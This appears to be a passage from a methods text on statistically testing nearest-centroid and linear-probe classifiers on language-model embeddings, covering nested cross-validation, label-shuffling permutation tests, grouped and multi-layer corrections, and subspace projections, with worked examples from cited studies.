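Nested cross-validation avoids this by putting one cross-validation inside another:

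1. Set aside an outer test fold.
2. Split the remaining data into inner folds and cross-validate every layer on them, fitting the centring, scaling and any subspace afresh each time.
3. Pick the layer with the highest inner accuracy.
4. Compute centroids at that layer from all the data outside the outer test fold.
5. Classify the outer test fold once, then repeat with the next one.

The chosen layer may differ between outer folds. The result therefore estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer, and should not be quoted as the accuracy of layer 17. Someone interested in a particular layer can name it in advance or report all of them. The same principle applies to any other choice that depends on the results, such as the pooling rule or the size of a subspace. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), which tests what models' embeddings reveal about causal evidence,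 follows this practice by refitting both the scaling and the classifier within each training fold.

Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, give a recent example of an un-nested choice. They extracted embeddings of 36,308 Reddit comments from seven language models. Each comment had one of 28 labels (27 emotions plus neutral). For each model, they clustered the embeddings without using the labels, then chose the layer where the clusters agreed best with the labels. They trained linear probes at that layer, using 70% of the comments for training, 15% for choosing the regularisation strength and 15% for the final test.

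The split is sound for fitting the probe's weights. But Iyer and colleagues chose the layer with a clustering analysis that used the labels of the whole dataset, including those of the comments in the final test. They acknowledge that the layer selection is not fully nested, and treat the scores as evidence that the labels are recoverable, not as an unbiased estimate for the best layer.

Using the test comments as well as the training comments to choose the layer probably doesn't matter much here. The layer was not picked by its probe score, there were over 5,000 test comments, and the probes' macro F1 (a measure of accuracy that gives each label equal weight) was between 0.36 and 0.40, far above what guessing among 28 labels would give. Comparisons between models that differ by a point or two are less reliable, especially since the rarest label, grief, counts as much towards the average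 as neutral. Grief had only 39 comments, about six of them in the test set, while neutral had 12,823. Choosing the layer from the training comments alone would have removed the doubt, but it would have required running the clustering again on 70% of the data.

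## Building a null distribution by shuffling labels

An accuracy of 65% on two equally common classes may be strong evidence that the embeddings carry information about the labels, or no evidence, depending on how much accuracy varies by chance. Schreiber and Krekelberg (2013), in *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging*, simulated thousands of brain-imaging datasets from pure noise and classified them with properly separated training and test data. The median accuracy was 50%, the chance level, but scores between 60% and 70% were not unusual. A permutation test measures this variation on the researcher's own data by repeating the analysis many times with randomly shuffled labels, which breaks any real link between the labels and the embeddings.

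### The algorithm

1. Run the whole cross-validated analysis with the true labels and record the accuracy, $a_0$.
2. Shuffle the labels, leaving the embeddings and the folds as they are.
3. Rerun every step that depends on the labels. In each fold, compute new centroids from the shuffled training labels and refit any subspace that was fitted to labels. If the labels helped to choose a layer, choose again.
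4. Classify the held-out examples, score them against their shuffled labels, and store the accuracy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $B$ shuffled accuracies, $a_1,\dots,a_B$.
6. Report

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b : a_b\ge a_0\}}{B+1},$$

where the symbol # counts the shuffles that did at least as well as the true labels. A small $p$ means that meaningless labels rarely do so well.

In *Covariance-based analysis of spindle-band EEG during declarative and non-declarative odor cueing*, Lai, Pandey and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure with a classifier related to the nearest-centroid rule. They recorded brain activity from 23 sleeping adults and assigned each recording to the nearer of two class means, one for an odour and one for an odourless control. For each analysis, they ran five-fold cross-validation five times, then repeated all 25 rounds on the same splits for each of 1,000 label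 shuffles.

Reusing stratified folds for shuffled labels can bias the null distribution, because stratification uses the true labels. Suppose five folds each contain two examples of each of two classes. After an unrestricted shuffle, only 42% of folds are still balanced on average. In the others, the class with more test examples has fewer training examples and so a noisier centroid. For the Euclidean rule, this lowers the average shuffled accuracy to about 34% at 4,096 effective dimensions and 46% at 50. Uninformative true labels would still average 50% in their balanced folds, so they would look better than the shuffles. Shuffling within each fold prevents this, as does drawing new stratified folds for every shuffle. Lai and colleagues balanced their folds for the true labels, so some of their shuffled folds were probably unbalanced unless they shuffled within folds.

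Ordinary leave-one-out doesn't have this problem. Its downward bias affects true and shuffled labels alike, so $p$ stays valid, although a real signal becomes harder to detect.

### The added one and the smallest possible p-value

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the p-value should be $(b+1)/(B+1)$ rather than $b/B$, the proportion of shuffles that match or beat the true accuracy. If the labels are uninformative, the true labelling is just one more random labelling, and its accuracy is equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ values. It therefore beats every shuffle with probability $1/(B+1)$, but $b/B$ would give a p-value of zero in that case. More generally, the chance that at most $b$ shuffles match or beat it is $(b+1)/(B+1)$. Ties count against the true labels, which can only make the test more cautious.

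With 20 shuffles, the plain proportion is at or below 0.05 when $b$ is 0 or 1. This happens in 2 out of 21 cases, so the false positive rate is 9.5% instead of the intended 5%. With 1,000 shuffles the rate is 5.1%, and the excess is harmless for a single test but matters when there are thousands. Phipson and Smyth describe an analysis of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene had an effect, about 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple tests could remove them. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the proofs and shows that adding the true labelling to the list of shuffles leads to the same corrected formula.

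The smallest p-value that $B$ shuffles can produce is $1/(B+1)$, or 0.001 with 999 shuffles. The data set a limit too. Two classes of four examples allow

$$\binom{8}{4}=70$$

labellings. Swapping the names of the two classes changes no centroid and no accuracy, so there are only 35 distinct splits. Even if the true split is better than all the others, it and its mirror image make up 2 of the 70 labellings, and $p$ is $2/70\approx0.029$. Running a million random shuffles would not help, because about one in 35 would reproduce the true split. With five examples per class the limit is 0.008, and with ten it is about 0.00001.

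When there are too many labellings to list, the p-value has some random error. With 999 shuffles, a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.007, so a result of 0.045 could easily be above 0.05 in a second run. Running more shuffles reduces this error.

### What the null hypothesis says

For independent examples, the null hypothesis is that embeddings in all classes come from the same distribution. Golland and Fischl (2003), in *Permutation Tests for Classification*, write it for two classes as $p(x\mid y=1)=p(x\mid y=-1)$ for every $x$. The more general version is exchangeability:

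$$(h_1,\dots,h_n;\;y_{\pi(1)},\dots,y_{\pi(n)})\;\overset{d}{=}\;(h_1,\dots,h_n;\;y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

for every permitted shuffle $\pi$. The symbol $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as". In words, if the null hypothesis is true, the data were just as likely to arrive with the shuffled labels as with the real ones.

In *Statistics for MVPA*, a set of lecture slides on classifying brain activity, Hebart warns against calling permutation tests assumption-free. The tests require exchangeability, which depends on how the researcher collected the data, but they don't require examples to be independent or normally distributed.

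The null hypothesis is that the classes have the same distribution, so a low p-value does not prove that their means differ. Classes with the same mean but different spreads also violate the hypothesis.

### Examples that come in groups

Suppose a researcher has four sentences, each in a calm and an angry version, and tests each sentence using centroids computed from the other three. Both embeddings of a sentence have a large component along a direction specific to that sentence, at right angles to the other sentences' directions. They also have a small component along a direction shared by all four sentences, positive for the calm version and negative for the angry one. The true labels match the sign of this component in every sentence, so the cosine rule classifies all eight examples correctly.

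| Sentence | True labels | Shuffled freely | Shuffled within sentences | Same swap in every sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | calm, angry | calm, calm | angry, calm | angry, calm |
| 2 | calm, angry | angry, angry | calm, angry | angry, calm |
| 3 | calm, angry | calm, angry | angry, calm | angry, calm |
| 4 | calm, angry | calm, angry | calm, angry | angry, calm |
| Accuracy | 100% | 75% | 0% | 100% |

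The free shuffle gives sentence 1 two calm versions, which the design of the experiment rules out. Under the null hypothesis, only the two labels within each sentence are exchangeable, so there are $2^4=16$ possible labellings. Two of them give 100% accuracy, eight give 75% and six give 0%, so the p-value is $2/16=0.125$. Free shuffling draws from all 70 labellings, and only the same two reach 100%, so its p-value is $2/70\approx0.029$.

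The larger number is correct. Suppose the two versions differ along the shared direction for some reason unrelated to tone, and a coin flip decides which version of each sentence to call calm. The labels would line up with that direction in all four sentences one time in eight, and whenever they did, the result would be significant under free shuffling. A test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% would therefore have an actual rate of 12.5%.

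The shuffle in the last column only renames the classes, even though it moves the labels in every sentence. The centroids are the same vectors with their names exchanged, so the accuracy doesn't change. If a program draws one random relabelling per round and applies it to every sentence, all the shuffled accuracies will equal the true accuracy and $p$ will always be 1, however many labels there are. The program has to draw a separate shuffle for each sentence.

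The same reasoning applies to topics and speakers when each contributes examples of every class. It also means that the number of groups limits how small the p-value can be. With two versions of each of $G$ sentences, there are $2^{G-1}$ distinct splits, so a p-value below 0.05 requires at least six sentences.

### When a whole group shares one label

Shuffling labels within groups changes nothing if all members of a group have the same label. In medical data, for example, every record from a patient has the label "patient". Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, therefore shuffle the labels across people and give all of a person's records the same shuffled label. With four patients and four controls, there are again only 70 ways to assign the labels, however many records each person contributes.

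Shuffling labels between people breaks the link between records and disease, but each person's records still share a label. If the same person has records in both the training and test sets, a classifier can still predict the shuffled label by recognising the person. The shuffled scores then centre well above chance, and the score with the true labels must exceed that higher level to be evidence that the classifier detects the disease.

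Chaibub Neto and colleagues use the median of the shuffled scores to measure how much the classifier relies on identity. They test this median against a second null distribution, which they build by shuffling the records across people. In data from a Parkinson's disease study, they find a high degree of identity confounding. Shuffling the labels of individual records would not have revealed it, because that also breaks the link between labels and identity, so a classifier that only recognises people would easily pass the test.

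Testing on people outside the training set brings the centre of the null distribution back to chance, but its width can still be wrong if the researcher shuffles single records. Schreiber and Krekelberg's simulated scans came in blocks, and neighbouring scans within a block were similar. If the classifier got one scan right, it usually got its neighbours right too, which made the accuracy vary more between datasets. Shuffling individual scans broke up these runs, so the null distribution was too narrow and the test gave too many false positives. When they shuffled whole blocks, the false positive rate was the intended 5%. Embeddings of successive tokens in a text are likely to cause the same problem if the whole text has one label.

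### Why a binomial test is not enough

A quicker way to get a p-value is to treat each prediction as a coin flip. If 60 of 100 are correct, the binomial distribution gives a 2.8% chance of getting at least that many right by luck. This is valid for one fixed classifier and 100 independent test examples. Hebart and colleagues advise against it whenever training or test data are reused, as they are in cross-validation.

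In the four-sentence example, the binomial distribution gives a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight examples right, but the correct figure is 1 in 8. The errors are related because both versions of a sentence are always right or wrong together, and any two folds share two of their three training sentences. The average accuracy over the 16 labellings is still exactly 50%. Under the null hypothesis, cross-validation with balanced training sets gives the right average, but the spread around it is not binomial.

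A binomial test can produce too few false positives or too many. In one of Schreiber and Krekelberg's simulations, with 15 blocks per class, a binomial test that counted 15 predictions rejected the null hypothesis in none of 1,000 noise datasets. They then tested each block ten times, pairing it with a different block from the other class each time. When they counted these as 150 separate predictions, the binomial test rejected the null hypothesis in 16% of the datasets. A t-test on the results from different folds also gave more than 5% false positives, even without repeats.

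### Where in the pipeline to shuffle

Golland and Fischl shuffled the labels of the whole dataset and then ran the complete cross-validation, with 1,000 random splits for each of 10,000 shuffles. Some researchers shuffle inside the cross-validation loop instead, or shuffle only the training labels. These choices can greatly change the result. The table shows five schemes applied to the four-sentence example, with labels shuffled within sentences each time.

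| What is shuffled | Share of shuffles that reach 100% accuracy |
|---|---|
| All labels, once, before cross-validation | 0.125 |
| All labels, again in every fold | 0.063 |
| Training labels only, once | 0.313 |
| Training labels only, again in every fold | 0.063 |
| Test labels only | 0.063 |

Only the first scheme gives the correct 0.125. A shuffled accuracy belongs in the null distribution only if the researcher would have obtained it had the shuffled labels been the real ones. In a real analysis, each example keeps the same label, which is used for training in some folds and for testing in another. All the other schemes break this pattern.

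*MVPA Permutation Schemes* (Etzel and Braver, 2013) compared four of these schemes on simulated brain data. For one dataset, shuffling all the labels once gave a p-value of 0.061, while the other three schemes gave 0.036, 0.032 and 0.028, so the choice of scheme determined whether the result was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Etzel recommended shuffling all the labels once for ordinary cross-validation, but thought that shuffling only the training labels or only the test labels might suit cases where the training and test data are separate datasets.

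*Cross-validation and permutations in MVPA* (2021) used simulations and found that the only valid strategy was to rerun the entire cross-validation on each shuffled dataset. Some software still uses other schemes. For example, *MVPANI*, a toolkit for analysing brain images, shuffles only the training labels. It also computes the p-value as a plain proportion, without adding one to the numerator and denominator.

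### Testing many layers at once

Testing each layer of a 32-layer language model gives 32 chances to find a p-value below 0.05 by chance alone. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it here to about 0.0016. Reaching a p-value that low requires at least 639 shuffles. The correction is too strict when neighbouring layers have similar embeddings, because their test results are far from independent.

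The maximum statistic accounts for the similarity between layers. In each round, the researcher applies the same shuffled labels to all the layers and records only the highest accuracy. The researcher then compares each layer's accuracy on the real labels with the distribution of these maxima. If no layer carries information about the labels, the chance that any of them exceeds the 95th percentile is about 5%.

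Suppose accuracies under the null hypothesis average 50% with a standard deviation of five points. A single layer would need about 58% to be significant. If 32 layers were independent, the 95th percentile of their maximum accuracy would be about 65%. If all the layers were identical, it would still be 58%. The threshold for real layers falls somewhere in between, and shuffling the labels estimates it without modeling the correlations between layers. This only works if every layer gets the same shuffle, because separate shuffles would make the layers look independent.

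The permutation test also accounts for the common practice of reporting the best layer, because it selects the best layer again for each shuffle. This makes the p-value valid, but the best layer's accuracy is still an inflated estimate, and correcting it requires nested cross-validation.

Brain researchers use the same approach for other kinds of choice. *Spectrotemporal content of human auditory working memory represented in functional connectivity patterns* shuffled labels 500 times within each scanning run and kept the highest group average across all the connectivity patterns tested. *Widespread aberrant functional connectivity throughout the whole brain in obstructive sleep apnea* kept the highest of ten accuracies, one for each number of selected features, in each of 10,000 rounds. However, it shuffled only the training labels, so the null distribution it used to correct for multiple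 tests is questionable.

Lai and colleagues tested 24 combinations of night, electrode group and time window. They used a different correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, and none of their effects remained significant after it. The shorter time windows lay inside the longer ones, so some combinations overlapped heavily, and a maximum statistic might therefore have been less strict than a Bonferroni correction.

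### The power lost by counting correct answers

A valid test can still miss real differences. Its power is the probability that it detects a difference that exists. Accuracy is not a very powerful statistic because it counts an example barely on the correct side of the boundary the same as one far inside.

Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, worked out the cost for two Gaussian classes with a known, shared covariance. They trained LDA on half the examples and tested it on the other half. After whitening, this is the Euclidean nearest-centroid rule. Let $n$ be the number of examples per class, $d$ the number of coordinates and $\Psi$ the distance between the whitened class means. When the signal is weak, the power of the accuracy test and that of the best possible test are approximately

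$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{n\Psi^2}{\sqrt{16\pi d}}-z_\alpha\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\!\left(\frac{n\Psi^2}{\sqrt{8d}}-z_\alpha\right),$$

where $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% false-positive rate. The two expressions depend on $n$, $d$ and $\Psi$ in the same way, which Ramdas and colleagues had not expected, because learning a classifier seems harder than detecting a difference. But the denominators differ by a factor of $\sqrt{2\pi}\approx2.5$, so the accuracy test needs about two and a half times as many examples. With a sample that gives the best test 80% power, the accuracy test has only about 26%.

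Some of that loss comes from using half the data for training, and cross-validation would recover part of it. In simulations, Rosenblatt (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, also found that tests based on accuracy detect differences less often than tests designed to compare two groups. The possible causes he examined include inefficient use of the data and the limited number of values accuracy can take. With eight test examples, accuracy has only nine possible values, so ties are common, and each tie raises the p-value.

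Researchers who only want to know whether two classes differ can shuffle labels in the same way but use a continuous statistic. One option is the average margin, which is how much higher each held-out embedding's cosine similarity is with its own centroid than with the most similar other centroid. Another is the squared distance between centroids, estimated from two separate halves of the data. Accuracy is still the natural statistic to report if the question is whether the nearest-centroid rule can decode the label. The choice of folds can then recover some statistical power. In the 2021 comparison of permutation strategies, repeatedly splitting the data in half was the most powerful scheme, although its accuracy was slightly lower than that of the others.

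### Ten identical p-values

*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) shows that a p-value can provide little information when the signal is strong. Zhao wrote 636 short sentences and gave each a score from −5 to 5 and one of seven ordered labels, from "collapse" (despair and self-blame) to "unity" (compassion and peace). Zhao then trained probes to predict the score and label from the embeddings of five models. For the permutation test, Zhao shuffled the labels 200 times and reran the probes on the same 20 train-test splits.

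| Model | Score prediction ($R^2$) | Label prediction (weighted F1) | Both p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.791 | 0.715 | 0.00498 |
| MPNet | 0.740 | 0.700 | 0.00498 |
| MiniLM | 0.632 | 0.653 | 0.00498 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.762 | 0.699 | 0.00498 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 24 | 0.778 | 0.568 | 0.00498 |

All ten p-values are $1/201$, the lowest that 200 shuffles allow. No shuffle did as well as the true labels, which is good evidence that each set of embeddings carries information about the labels. Because the p-values are all equal, they can't be used to rank the five models or to tell whether the scores are easier to recover than the seven labels. For example, Qwen2.5 is second best at predicting scores and clearly the worst at predicting labels, but its two p-values are identical. More shuffles would probably have lowered all ten by the same amount.

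The number of shuffles was also only just sufficient. A Bonferroni correction for ten tests sets the threshold at 0.005, just above 0.00498, the smallest p-value these shuffles could produce. An eleventh test would have lowered the threshold below 0.00498, so no result could have been significant, however strong the signal.

Zhao chose layer 24 of Qwen2.5 after using the labels in a preliminary comparison of layers, but the permutation test, as described, repeats only the probing. Strictly, it should have repeated the layer selection for each shuffle too. Leaving this out is unlikely to matter for a signal this strong, but it could for a weak one.

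Even when p-values differ, they are not a reliable way to rank classifiers. Golland and Fischl classified brain scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease, using 40 training scans and test sets of three sizes. Accuracy was 70% or 71% each time, but the p-value was 0.17 with 10 test scans, 0.05 with 20 and 0.007 with 40. Arias, Arratia and Duarte-López (2017), in *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests*, graded the results of 2,331 experiments as good, neutral or poor, once by F-score and once by p-value. The two grades disagreed in about half the experiments, and 182 experiments had a poor F-score but a good p-value. To compare two models or two layers, a researcher has to test the difference between their accuracies directly.

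### What label shuffling leaves untested

Every shuffle uses the same embeddings, so the test can only show whether the labels are related to the vectors, not which feature of the vectors makes the labels recoverable or whether the model learned that feature from text. In Zhao's data, sentences with higher labels tend to use more reflective phrasing, so embeddings that captured only phrasing could score higher with the real labels than with any shuffled ones. For this reason, Zhao compared the models with a word-count baseline.

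Other null distributions come from changing the embeddings instead of the labels. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes one that shuffles each coordinate separately among the examples of a class. This preserves the class averages but destroys the correlations between coordinates within a class, so it tests whether a classifier benefits from those correlations. The centroid rule does not use these correlations, and in language models they often cause its errors, so shuffling would probably raise its accuracy.

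Quigley (2026), in *Matched-Null Testing of Word Embedding Geometry*, examines claims about the shape of an embedding space, which involve no labels at all. The study uses GloVe and Word2Vec, two sets of static word embeddings with 300 coordinates. Its main comparison is with a covariance-matched null: random vectors from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real embeddings. For a statistic $T$, the result is

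$$\sigma_T=\frac{T(\text{embeddings})-\text{mean of }T\text{ over the random sets}}{\text{standard deviation of }T\text{ over the random sets}},$$

and Quigley treats a difference of about three standard deviations, in the predicted direction, as evidence of structure beyond the covariance.

One of the statistics estimates the number of dimensions around each word from the distances to its 20 nearest neighbours. For 2,000 words scaled to length 1, it gave 26 to 27. The random vectors fill all 300 dimensions by construction but gave only 61 to 71, so most of the reduction from 300 comes from the estimator and the covariance. The evidence for hidden structure is the remaining difference between the words' 26 to 27 and the random vectors' 61 to 71.

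To test whether that gap comes from language, Quigley retrained both kinds of embedding on part of Wikipedia and on three copies of it with the words in random order. Shuffling the text keeps each word's frequency but destroys its contexts. The embeddings from shuffled text showed at most 13% of the original gap, so the gap depends mostly on which words occur together.

The two comparisons can give different results. Quigley also measured curvature, which in this setting reflects how much the neighbourhoods of adjacent words overlap. All the models trained on intact text had more overlap than their random counterparts, but skip-gram, the method behind Word2Vec, kept 91% of this excess when trained on shuffled text. In the shuffled-text model, the overlap came from hubs, a few words that are close neighbours of many others. The intact-text model had few hubs, so its excess must have another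 source, which Quigley could not identify. A third statistic, which other researchers had used as a sign of tree-like structure, was within two standard deviations of its random counterpart.

Most of these comparisons use only ten random sets, and the results come from one portion of Wikipedia and one trained model of each kind. Ten random sets cannot produce a p-value below 1/11, so Quigley reports standard deviations instead, but estimates from only ten values are rough. The random sets also did not match Word2Vec's effective dimension, although this mismatch makes the main findings more conservative.

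Shuffled text would be a useful control for a nearest-centroid analysis too. Suppose the centroid rule predicts parts of speech from static word embeddings more accurately with the true labels than with any shuffled labels. Word frequency differs between parts of speech, and according to earlier work that Quigley cites, cosine similarities still depend on frequency in embeddings trained on shuffled text. If the rule also beat chance on those embeddings, some of its original accuracy could come from frequency alone. Shuffling the labels would not reveal this, because it breaks the link between labels and frequency along with every other link between labels and embeddings. Retraining on shuffled text is practical for static embeddings but would usually take too much compute for a large language model.

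## Dividing the embedding space into subspaces

When a nearest-centroid classifier is more accurate with the real labels than with shuffled ones, researchers usually want to know which part of the embedding the accuracy comes from. The answer they get from a subspace depends heavily on how they chose its directions, and some choices determine the answer regardless of the data.

### What projection does to a cosine

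As before, the columns of $U$ are the directions of the subspace, and $P=UU^\top$ projects an embedding onto it. The matrix $I-P$ projects onto the complement, which contains everything at right angles to the subspace. The projected cosine is

$$\cos(Ph,Pc_k)=\frac{h^\top P\,c_k}{\|Ph\|\,\|Pc_k\|}.$$

Projection changes the numerator of cosine similarity because the dot product loses the contribution of the discarded directions. It also changes the denominator because both vectors get shorter, often by different proportions.

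Suppose an embedding is (1, 2, 6), and the centroids are (2, 1, 6) for class A and (1, 2, 3) for class B. The subspace consists of the first two coordinates.

| | Dot product | Product of lengths | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, all coordinates | 40 | 41.0 | 0.98 |
| B, all coordinates | 23 | 24.0 | 0.96 |
| A, first two coordinates | 4 | 5.0 | 0.80 |
| B, first two coordinates | 5 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

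The third coordinate accounts for 36 of A's dot product of 40 and for most of the length of all three vectors. Removing it changes the label from A to B.

The cosine rule divides by the length of an embedding's projection onto the subspace, so it treats the direction of a very short projection like any other, even though that direction may be mostly noise. Low accuracy in a small subspace can come partly from such projections.

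### Ways of choosing the directions

| Subspace | How to find it | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Leading principal components | Take the directions along which embeddings vary most | The property causes a lot of variation |
| Remaining principal components | Take everything at right angles to the leading ones | The dominant variation is irrelevant to the property |
| Span of the centroids | Take the centred class averages and all their combinations | The classes differ in their averages |
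| Discriminant or partial-least-squares directions | Use labels to find directions that separate the classes or vary with the label | There are enough labelled examples to estimate them |
| Complement of a nuisance property | Find the directions of, say, text length, and remove them | The nuisance lies along a few directions that the label does not share |
| Random directions | Draw them without looking at the data | Nothing, so they serve as a baseline |

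With $K$ classes, the centred centroids span at most $K-1$ dimensions, and projecting onto that span never changes the label that the nearest-centroid rule assigns. Every centroid lies inside the span, so the projection leaves each $h\cdot c_k$ unchanged, and shortening $h$ multiplies all its cosines by the same number. The rule is therefore as accurate with $K-1$ directions as with all 4,096. In the orthogonal complement, every centroid is at the origin, so the rule cannot choose a class. Both results hold for any data, so they are not evidence of how compactly a model stores the property.

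Partial least squares (PLS) finds its directions one at a time. The first is the direction whose scores have the largest covariance with the label, which for two classes is the difference between the centroids. PLS then subtracts from each embedding the part predicted by its score, and finds the next direction in what remains.

### What a subspace contains and what it leaves outside

A probe can score highly inside a subspace even when the same information is also present outside it. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) therefore use four measures. Retention is a probe's accuracy on the concept inside the subspace, and leakage is its accuracy in the complement. Purity and interference are a probe's error rates on a second concept, inside the subspace and in the complement respectively. A good subspace has high retention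 and purity, and low leakage and interference.

They applied the measures to BERT embeddings of short biographies, each labelled with one of 28 professions and one of two genders. They used one part of the data to find the subspace, a second to train linear probes and a third to test the probes. The table shows the results for profession subspaces, with gender as the second concept.

| Subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
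|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.4% | 74.3% | 4.6% | 0.9% |
| Logistic-regression weights | 77.7% | 63.8% | 13.5% | 0.8% |
| LDA directions | 76.0% | 63.0% | 26.6% | 0.8% |
| Span of the centroids | 72.2% | 29.8% | 0.8% | 14.8% |
| Covariance with the labels | 72.0% | 30.0% | 0.8% | 15.2% |
| LEACE | 76.0% | 30.0% | 26.6% | 15.1% |
| Best possible | 74.7% | 30.0% | 46.5% | 0.9% |

For retention, "best possible" means the accuracy of a probe on the full embedding, though a probe on fewer dimensions can slightly exceed this because it generalises better. For leakage, it means the accuracy of always guessing the most common profession.

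The weights of a trained probe retain the most accuracy, but a new probe still reaches 63.8% after they are removed. Removing the span of the centroids leaves a new probe at chance. The earlier example shows why, with centroids at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and within-class variances of 4 on the first coordinate and 0.25 on the second. The LDA direction runs almost entirely along the second coordinate and gives 98% accuracy. Removing it still leaves 68%, because the classes also differ on the first coordinate. The line between the centroids gives only 83%, but removing it makes the two class averages identical, so a linear probe gets 50%.

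LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, combines LDA and the covariance method. It measures an embedding with LDA's weights but subtracts the result along the directions in which the centroids differ. This explains why its retention matches LDA's and its leakage matches the covariance method's. Its projection is oblique, meaning that the parts it keeps and discards are not at right angles.

The interference column shows how much removing a nuisance increases a probe's error. A probe on the full embedding gets gender wrong 0.9% of the time. Removing the centroid differences between professions raises the error to about 15%, probably because professions differ in their gender balance, so their averages also differ along gender directions. A researcher who finds that gender is harder to decode after removing profession can conclude that the two overlap, but not that the gender information was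 only information about profession.

Some concepts do not fit into a small subspace. In HuBERT, a speech model with 768-dimensional embeddings, Naowarat and colleagues estimated speaker subspaces from one group of people and tested them on another. With LEACE directions from 1,172 speakers, 40 dimensions gave 61% accuracy at identifying new speakers, compared with 80% for the full embedding. Reaching 79% took 700 dimensions. That larger subspace also held most of the information about which speech sound a person was making, as the error rate for identifying sounds had fallen from 89% to 14%.

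### A sweep over supervised dimensions

*The Confidence Manifold* examines how many dimensions a probe needs to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It covers 11 models from five families, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The main dataset is TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each input is a question followed by a correct or incorrect answer, and the probe classifies the model's embedding of the last token. All answers to a question stay in the same fold.

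The reported scores are AUCs, the fraction of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. If three correct answers score 5, 3 and 2, and two incorrect ones score 4 and 1, the correct answer scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. Because AUC depends only on the ranking, a badly placed boundary between the classes does not lower it.

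For each model, the study fitted PLS directions on the training folds and trained a logistic-regression probe on the first few directions. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | 1 dimension | 3 | 8 | 32 | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.758 | 0.720 | 0.621 | 3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.814 | 0.858 | 0.873 | 0.810 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.860 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.849 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.939 | 2 |

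All 11 models peak between 2 and 8 dimensions and then decline, although the decline is tiny in the largest model.

In an 8-dimensional PLS subspace, a nearest-centroid classifier with one centroid per class came within 0.02 AUC of the trained probe in each of nine models. On Qwen2-7B with 400 labelled examples, it scored slightly higher than the probe (0.907 against 0.894). Using two centroids per class lowered the AUC from 0.913 to 0.886, and using three lowered it to 0.897, so neither class seems to consist of a few separate clusters.

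Much of this works without a subspace. In the same nine models, the difference of means in the full embedding space scored 0.72 to 0.91 after every coordinate was rescaled to the same spread. Without rescaling, GPT-2 fell to 0.47 because a few coordinates with very large values dominated the comparison. The other four models tested without rescaling scored 0.73 to 0.90.

### Why extra dimensions can lower the score

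The 32-dimensional subspace includes the first three PLS directions, so it cannot contain less information than they do. What changes is how well the classifier can estimate what to do with it. Suppose that two classes have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that their true centroids are $\delta$ apart along just one of $r$ directions. With $m$ training examples per class, each of the other $r-1$ directions adds a random difference with variance $2/m$ to the estimated centroids. These errors tilt the line between the centroids away from the informative direction, and the AUC becomes about

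$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{\delta^2+2(r-1)/m}}\right).$$

The table gives the result for $\delta=2$.

| Dimensions | AUC, 10 examples per class | AUC, 1,000 examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

Extra dimensions make a trained probe worse in a similar way, because it has more weights to fit from the same examples. In GPT-2, the standard deviation of the AUC across folds grew from 0.003 with one PLS dimension to 0.034 with 32, which is consistent with the extra dimensions mainly adding estimation error.

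The finding of 2 to 8 dimensions is hard to interpret because, with two classes, a linear probe always scores embeddings along a single direction, however large the subspace. PLS with one component uses the difference of means, and with all possible components it reaches the least-squares solution, which for two classes points in the LDA direction. The number of components therefore controls how far PLS moves from the difference of means towards LDA. LDA scored only 0.549 on GPT-2, probably because there were too few data to estimate its covariance matrix well. A peak at three components may be the best compromise for that amount of data, and need not mean that correctness occupies three dimensions.

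The same reasoning applies to the gain of 0.034 to 0.081 that eight PLS dimensions gave over the difference of means. This gain probably comes from the subtraction step in PLS, which partly corrects for correlated variation, as LDA does. *The Confidence Manifold* attributes it to discarding noisy directions, but the PLS subspace contains the line between the centroids, and a plain projection that keeps this line leaves the centroid rule's labels unchanged. If the subtraction step does explain the gain, two centroids suffice in the subspace because PLS has already partly corrected for covariance.

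The best number of dimensions also changes with the dataset. In a separate sweep on Qwen2-7B, it was 12 for TruthfulQA, 3 for science questions, 5 for fact verification and 2 for common-sense questions. The directions change too. Probes trained on TruthfulQA in a five-dimensional subspace averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on the other three datasets. Training on several datasets at once raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models tested, but hardly helped the GPT-2 models.

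On another dataset, HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, while probes trained on HaluEval itself reached about 0.98. Unrelated directions should score around 0.5, so the lowest scores mean that the TruthfulQA probes largely reversed the ranking. The ordinary cosine between the two datasets' directions was close to zero (0.08 in absolute value), but ordinary cosine can miss such a relationship, as the comparison with Mahalanobis cosine showed.

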